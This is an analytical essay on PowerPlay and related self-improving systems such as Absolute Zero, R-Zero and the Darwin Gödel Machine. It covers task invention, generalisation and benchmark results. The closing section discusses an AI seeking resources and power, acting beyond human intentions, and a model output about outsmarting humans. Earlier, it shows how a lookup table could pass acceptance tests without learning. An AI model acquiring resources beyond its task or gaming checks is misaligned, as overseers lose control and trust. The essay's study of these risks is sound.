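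A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, so it can in principle speed up its own method of improvement. PowerPlay changes the solver but leaves the loop, the acceptance test and the search procedure as the user wrote them. The search can still reuse stored code and raise the probability of programs that resemble earlier successes.

This freedom requires difficult proofs. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that the proof has to reason about future rewards while accounting for all possible later self-modifications. The machine must also forgo any improvement, however useful, that it cannot prove from its axioms within its time and memory limits. PowerPlay can use formal proofs for validation too, but where it can reset the environment, it needs only a limited number of runs with fixed time limits. This establishes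 less than a Gödel machine's proof, because a successful validation shows only that the solver can do one more task, or the same task more efficiently, not whether that will ever matter.

Recent systems named after the Gödel machine also test changes instead of proving their value. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents edit their own code, scored the results on programming benchmarks and kept an archive of every agent that could still edit code. This raised the score on one benchmark from 20% to 50%. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's benchmark score can differ from its potential for further self-improvement. Their system, first released in 2025, estimates the long-term success of an agent's whole line of descendants.

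### How the solver can help to find its next task

PowerPlay has a more limited form of self-reference than the Gödel machine. Finding the next acceptable pair of task and modified solver is itself a computational problem, so Schmidhuber suggests giving it to the solver as an external task. A candidate program writes a formal description of what makes a pair acceptable, and the solver reads it and proposes a pair. If the solver has learned to prove theorems, it might also prove that the pair is valid. Otherwise, the candidate program can use the proposal as a hint to narrow the search.

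Bad proposals only waste time, because every pair must still pass the acceptance test, but good ones could speed up the search considerably. A program that runs the solver on the description and then validates the output can be much shorter than one that spells out the task and the modification, so universal search would try it earlier. As the solver improved, the same short program could keep producing new pairs.

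It is difficult to get a solver that is good at designing solvers. The acceptance test doesn't favour skills that help with later searches over any others, and a repertoire of easily validated tasks may contain nothing that helps with solver design. The 2012 experiments did not test whether PowerPlay can produce such a solver.

### The analogy with Gödel's sequence of theories

Schmidhuber also compares PowerPlay with a construction from logic. Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, in its modern form, applies to any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For each such theory, there is a true statement that its axioms cannot prove. Adding this statement as a new axiom gives a theory that proves everything the old one did and at least one thing more. If the original axioms are true, the extended set is true as well, so the theorem applies again and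 yields another unprovable statement, and the process can be repeated forever.

In the analogy, the solver is the theory, and the tasks it can do are the theorems. Each step of PowerPlay keeps the old theorems provable within their time limits and makes one previously unprovable theorem provable. The two sequences grow in the same way, but extending a theory is easier than extending a solver. Adding an axiom takes no search for a solution and can't invalidate an old proof, because every earlier axiom is still there, whereas changing a solver can easily destroy an old skill. The version of PowerPlay that freezes all old code and only adds to it is closer to adding axioms.

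PowerPlay also differs in what counts as new. A task may be new simply because the old solver needs 12 steps and the task allows only 8, whereas Gödel's statement has no proof in the old theory, however long one searches.

The most serious flaw in the analogy with Gödel's method is that PowerPlay may run out of new tasks. It has to search for each one, and a solver of fixed size can take only finitely many forms, so a next task isn't guaranteed to exist. Gödel's method instead constructs the next statement from the theory itself, so every suitable consistent theory has one.

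## Would a system that invents its own tasks keep improving?

Schmidhuber calls PowerPlay a way to train "an increasingly general problem solver". He sees few limits, apart from those of computability, to what its most general variants may do. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe the self-play in PowerPlay and one of its forerunners as "enabling theoretically never-ending progress". For such progress to be useful, four things have to be true:

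1. There is always another task to add.
2. Finding it stays affordable.
3. A solver with a larger repertoire generalises better.
4. That generality helps with tasks people care about.

### A solver of fixed size runs out of tasks

Under Variant I, the same solver can never occur twice. The search would not have accepted task T_{j+1} unless version s_j failed it, and any later version s_i must be able to do every task accepted so far, including T_{j+1}. So s_i and s_j must differ. If the set S of possible solvers is finite, there can be at most |S| − 1 acceptances, including those of compression tasks, because s_0 is one member of S and each acceptance requires a new one. This assumes that a given solver always gets the same result on a given task, as in a deterministic environment.

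The bound can be enormous. If each of the 1,120 weights in the 2012 fovea network took 32 bits, the network would have 2^35,840 possible settings. Even a perfect search could not go on forever, and the actual search would probably stall long before it reached that number.

Adding memory alone does not remove the limit. Each task's size limit also applies to all later solvers, so once the first task is accepted, every later solver must be shorter than n_1 bits, and only 2^n_1 − 1 programs are that short. For Variant I to run forever, the user has to drop the size limits and provide storage that keeps growing. Schmidhuber mentions dropping the limits, but his example is a network of fixed size.

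The counting argument does not apply to Variant II, which can return to an earlier solver. But Variant II can keep accepting tasks without improving. In one example, the cost function from before has α = 1, a time limit of 100, a reward of 120 and a threshold ε of 5. Solver A has 510 bits and always prints 1, while solver B has 500 bits and always prints 0. Each takes 10 steps, so a solved task lowers the cost by 110 and a failed one raises it by 100.

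| New task asks for | Present solver and its cost | New solver and its cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a new input | B, 600 | A, 400 | 200 |
| 0 on a new input | A, 500 | B, 490 | 10 |
| 1 on a new input | B, 590 | A, 390 | 200 |
| 0 on a new input | A, 490 | B, 480 | 10 |

The system could switch between A and B forever, and every switch would meet the acceptance rule.

There is always a next task for a Variant I solver that can grow without limit. The task can use an input that no earlier task has used, and its required answer can be any output other than the one the solver produces after running for t steps. A slightly larger solver can then store that answer as an exception.

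### The cost of the next task

Schmidhuber expects new tasks to become harder and harder to find. He compares the system with people, who find it harder to learn truly new behaviours after the rapid exploration of infancy.

A rough calculation shows how steep the increase could be for a solver of fixed size. Suppose a random change has a 99% chance of leaving each old skill intact, independently of the others. With 300 tasks in the repertoire, about one change in 20 preserves them all. With 1,000 tasks, only about one in 23,000 does. A modular solver would do better, because each change would affect only a few skills.

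Freezing old code protects old skills, but the solver then needs more and more storage. If storage is unlimited, the search can stay easy, because a single short candidate program could succeed at every step by finding the first input that has no stored answer, choosing an answer and adding it to the solver. The program never gets longer and cannot damage an old skill. Only its running time grows, because it has to read past the existing entries. A growing solver can therefore satisfy the first two premises without learning anything general from its tasks.

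### A lookup table passes the test forever

A solver could be just a table of questions and eight-bit answers that prints nothing if a question isn't in the table. Each new task is an unused question with a randomly chosen answer. The old solver fails the task because it prints nothing, and the new solver succeeds because its table has one more entry. The old entries are unchanged, and if the solver reads the table from the top, finding them takes no longer. Each new task and solver therefore pass the acceptance test together. After 1,000 tasks the table holds 1,000 answers, but the solver still fails on the next new question.

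Schmidhuber asks what prevents PowerPlay from "inventing trivial tasks forever" by giving each new task an unused part of the solver, and he offers three answers. First, once the solver reaches its storage limit, it has to compress old solutions so that the same short piece of code serves several tasks. Second, on many architectures this sharing should start much earlier, even if storage can grow, because tasks that reuse existing code will often be easier to find than tasks that need new code. Third, the system can set itself the task of compressing its solver. By Occam's razor, a shorter solver that does the same tasks tends to generalise better.

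Compression only works if the tasks have something in common. Fewer than one in 1,000 tables of random answers can be shortened by more than ten bits. If a solver of fixed size fills up with such tables, Variant I can neither compress them nor drop them, so it stops. The storage limit also conflicts with endless growth, because the same limit that forces the solver to generalise makes the number of possible solvers finite.

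If storage can grow, whether the system keeps improving depends on whether its search finds ways to reuse code more easily than ways to add a table entry. That varies with the programming language, the permitted tasks and the penalty for using memory, all of which the user chooses. For example, a user could rule out freely invented answers by permitting only tasks whose answers come from running a program or acting in an environment, though the acceptance test doesn't require this.

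### From self-made tasks to useful ones

Schmidhuber suggests two ways of applying the solver to external tasks. The user can insert them into the loop, where the solver must learn them without forgetting anything. The code it learns makes related tasks easier to find later, so regular external goals could push the system in a useful direction. Alternatively, the user can copy the solver and search for a version of the copy that does the task, even if it loses its old skills. This may be much faster than starting from scratch if the old solutions contain reusable knowledge.

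Old skills can also slow down the search, as Schmidhuber concedes. Suppose each instruction in a candidate program is chosen from a list, and useless stored routines double the list's length. Each instruction then takes one more bit to specify. A ten-instruction solution that uses none of the stored routines becomes about 1,000 (2^10) times less likely, and universal search takes that much longer to reach it.

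Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *One Big Net For Everything* plans a single network called ONE and includes a safeguard against old skills slowing the search for new ones. A copy of the trained network tries to learn each new task while an untrained copy tries the same task from scratch, with equal time for both. The search therefore takes at most about twice as long as starting from scratch, even if the old skills don't help. Once either copy succeeds, ONE learns the new skill from traces of the successful attempt. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that skills transfer.

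More recent work on robots does. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, had language-model agents practise in a simulator for 50 rounds before they received any outside task. In each round the agents proposed several tasks, and the system chose the one with the highest product of two scores. One score favoured combinations of object and skill that the agents had rarely tried. The other was 4r(1 − r), where r is the estimated success rate of the skills involved, so it was highest when r was one half. Code from successful attempts went into a library, which the agents then used on 60 held-out tasks:

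| Source of the skills | Success with a simple agent | Success with the full agent team |
|---|---|---|
| No play | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random play | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Self-chosen play | 32.3% | 44.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 20.6 percentage points came partly from play and partly from a better system for carrying out tasks. Self-chosen play alone added eight or nine points, while random play added no more than two. When Zhang and colleagues gave the library to the simple agent in a different simulator, its average success rate rose from 40.3% to 49.1%, although its success rate at passing an object between two arms fell from 24% to 20%.

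This supports the claims that self-chosen tasks can prepare a system for tasks set by others and that the choice of tasks matters. But the agents relied on a capable pretrained model, the library had no test like PowerPlay's, and 50 rounds are too few to show whether the benefit keeps growing.

### Absolute Zero: a language model that writes its own problems

The system in *Absolute Zero* uses one pretrained language model both to propose coding tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. A Python interpreter runs the program to check that it works and to compute the output. There are three kinds of task:

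- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that produces a given output.
- Induction: write the program from a short message and half of a set of input-output pairs.

In induction tasks, the interpreter also tests the answer on the pairs the solver has not seen. A program that only lists the visible examples, like the lookup table above, would fail. The proposer can't make up an output, because the interpreter computes it.

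The system judges a proposed task by letting the solver try it eight times. The proposer's reward is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate. One success in eight gives a reward of 0.875, and seven give 0.125. Zhao and colleagues say they want to reward moderate difficulty most, but their formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver occasionally solves. Reinforcement learning then trains the model as both proposer and solver.

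| | PowerPlay, Variant I | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Any solver, even an untrained one | A pretrained language model |
| Choice of task | The first acceptable pair found | Rewards for tasks the solver sometimes solves |
| New task | The new solver must succeed | Training makes success more likely |
| Old tasks | The new solver must still do all of them | No check |

In the main result, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in code, raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the self-made tasks were all about code. Code models trained on human-made problems had gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3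 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

This is good evidence that self-made tasks can help with tasks people care about, but weaker evidence that learning to choose tasks matters. The general 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after training with the full method. It still reached 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer. With no retention test to prevent it, the general 14-billion-parameter model also fell from 78.0 to 70.7 on the coding benchmark HumanEval+, while all its other scores rose.

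### Does self-play go beyond the original model?

A higher score may mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries. An advantage that disappears with more attempts therefore suggests greater reliability rather than new abilities.

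Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters showed this pattern. The trained models did better than the originals when given few attempts, and the originals did better when given many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. As training went on, the proposer wrote harder questions, but the models' outputs became less varied, which leaves less room for exploration.

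Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. This limit may exclude few solutions, since a language model usually gives even very unlikely text some small probability. Training could still make a solution practical that the original model would find only once in a billion attempts, and no feasible number of attempts could distinguish such a solution from one with zero probability. PowerPlay would count greater reliability as progress too, because finding an answer in one attempt instead of twenty resembles its task of solving an old problem in less time. But such gains run out once the model reliably solves everything it could already solve occasionally.

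Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar system called R-Zero in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. R-Zero has no interpreter and treats the most common answer among the solver's attempts as correct. A measure of the variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The measure later recovered, but mainly because the questions became much longer. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to their length.

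They addressed this by adding a small amount of human-made material. R-Zero raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.9 to 53.7. Their new system, which also used 5% of a collection of 232,000 human-made problems, reached 56.7. The comparison isn't independent, because the team includes developers of R-Zero and was presenting its successor.

Variety does not always decline, however. Zhao and colleagues report that the programs and answers in Absolute Zero became more varied during training. This may be because the system gets correct answers from an interpreter outside the model. All these results come from fairly small models and short training runs, so they cannot settle what would happen in the long run.

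### The warning in the PowerPlay report

Schmidhuber ends his report by warning that it may not be advisable to let a general variant of PowerPlay loose on the internet, possibly with control over physical devices and the ability to acquire more computers and other resources. Such a system would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict. Its curiosity "may conflict with human intentions on occasion" and could also harm the system itself.

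Part of this concern follows from Variant I's acceptance test, which compares what the old and new solvers can do and has no term for human goals, so a harmful task can pass just as a harmless one can. External tasks bring in human goals, but they only add skills and don't exclude other tasks. To exclude a task, the user has to restrict the set of permitted tasks or what the programs can do.

The test also controls only which solver the system keeps, not what candidate programs do during the search. If a candidate fails, the search can undo the candidate's changes to memory, but it can't unsend a message or repair a broken object.

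The idea that PowerPlay would seek power is conjecture, and the 2012 experiments give no evidence for or against it. Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay's drive to increase its problem-solving capacity with the way many people seek power once their basic needs are met. But the search is greedy, so nothing in its definition favors collecting resources for later. Resources could still help with the current task. If programs can acquire extra processors, Schmidhuber would measure a solver's time steps by a physical clock instead of counting instructions. A solver with more processors could then do more in each step, which might help it pass the test.

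Zhao and colleagues report a worrying example from Absolute Zero. A version based on the model Llama-3.1-8B wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The model was apparently proposing a task, because the sentence follows a plan to design a Python function whose output is extremely hard to predict. Its instructions for proposing tasks asked for puzzles difficult enough for an IQ test, so the example is weak evidence that the model had acquired a goal of its own. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such systems still need oversight. Their system rejects proposed programs that use certain Python modules, including one for starting other processes, but they say they have not addressed how to manage a self-improving system safely.
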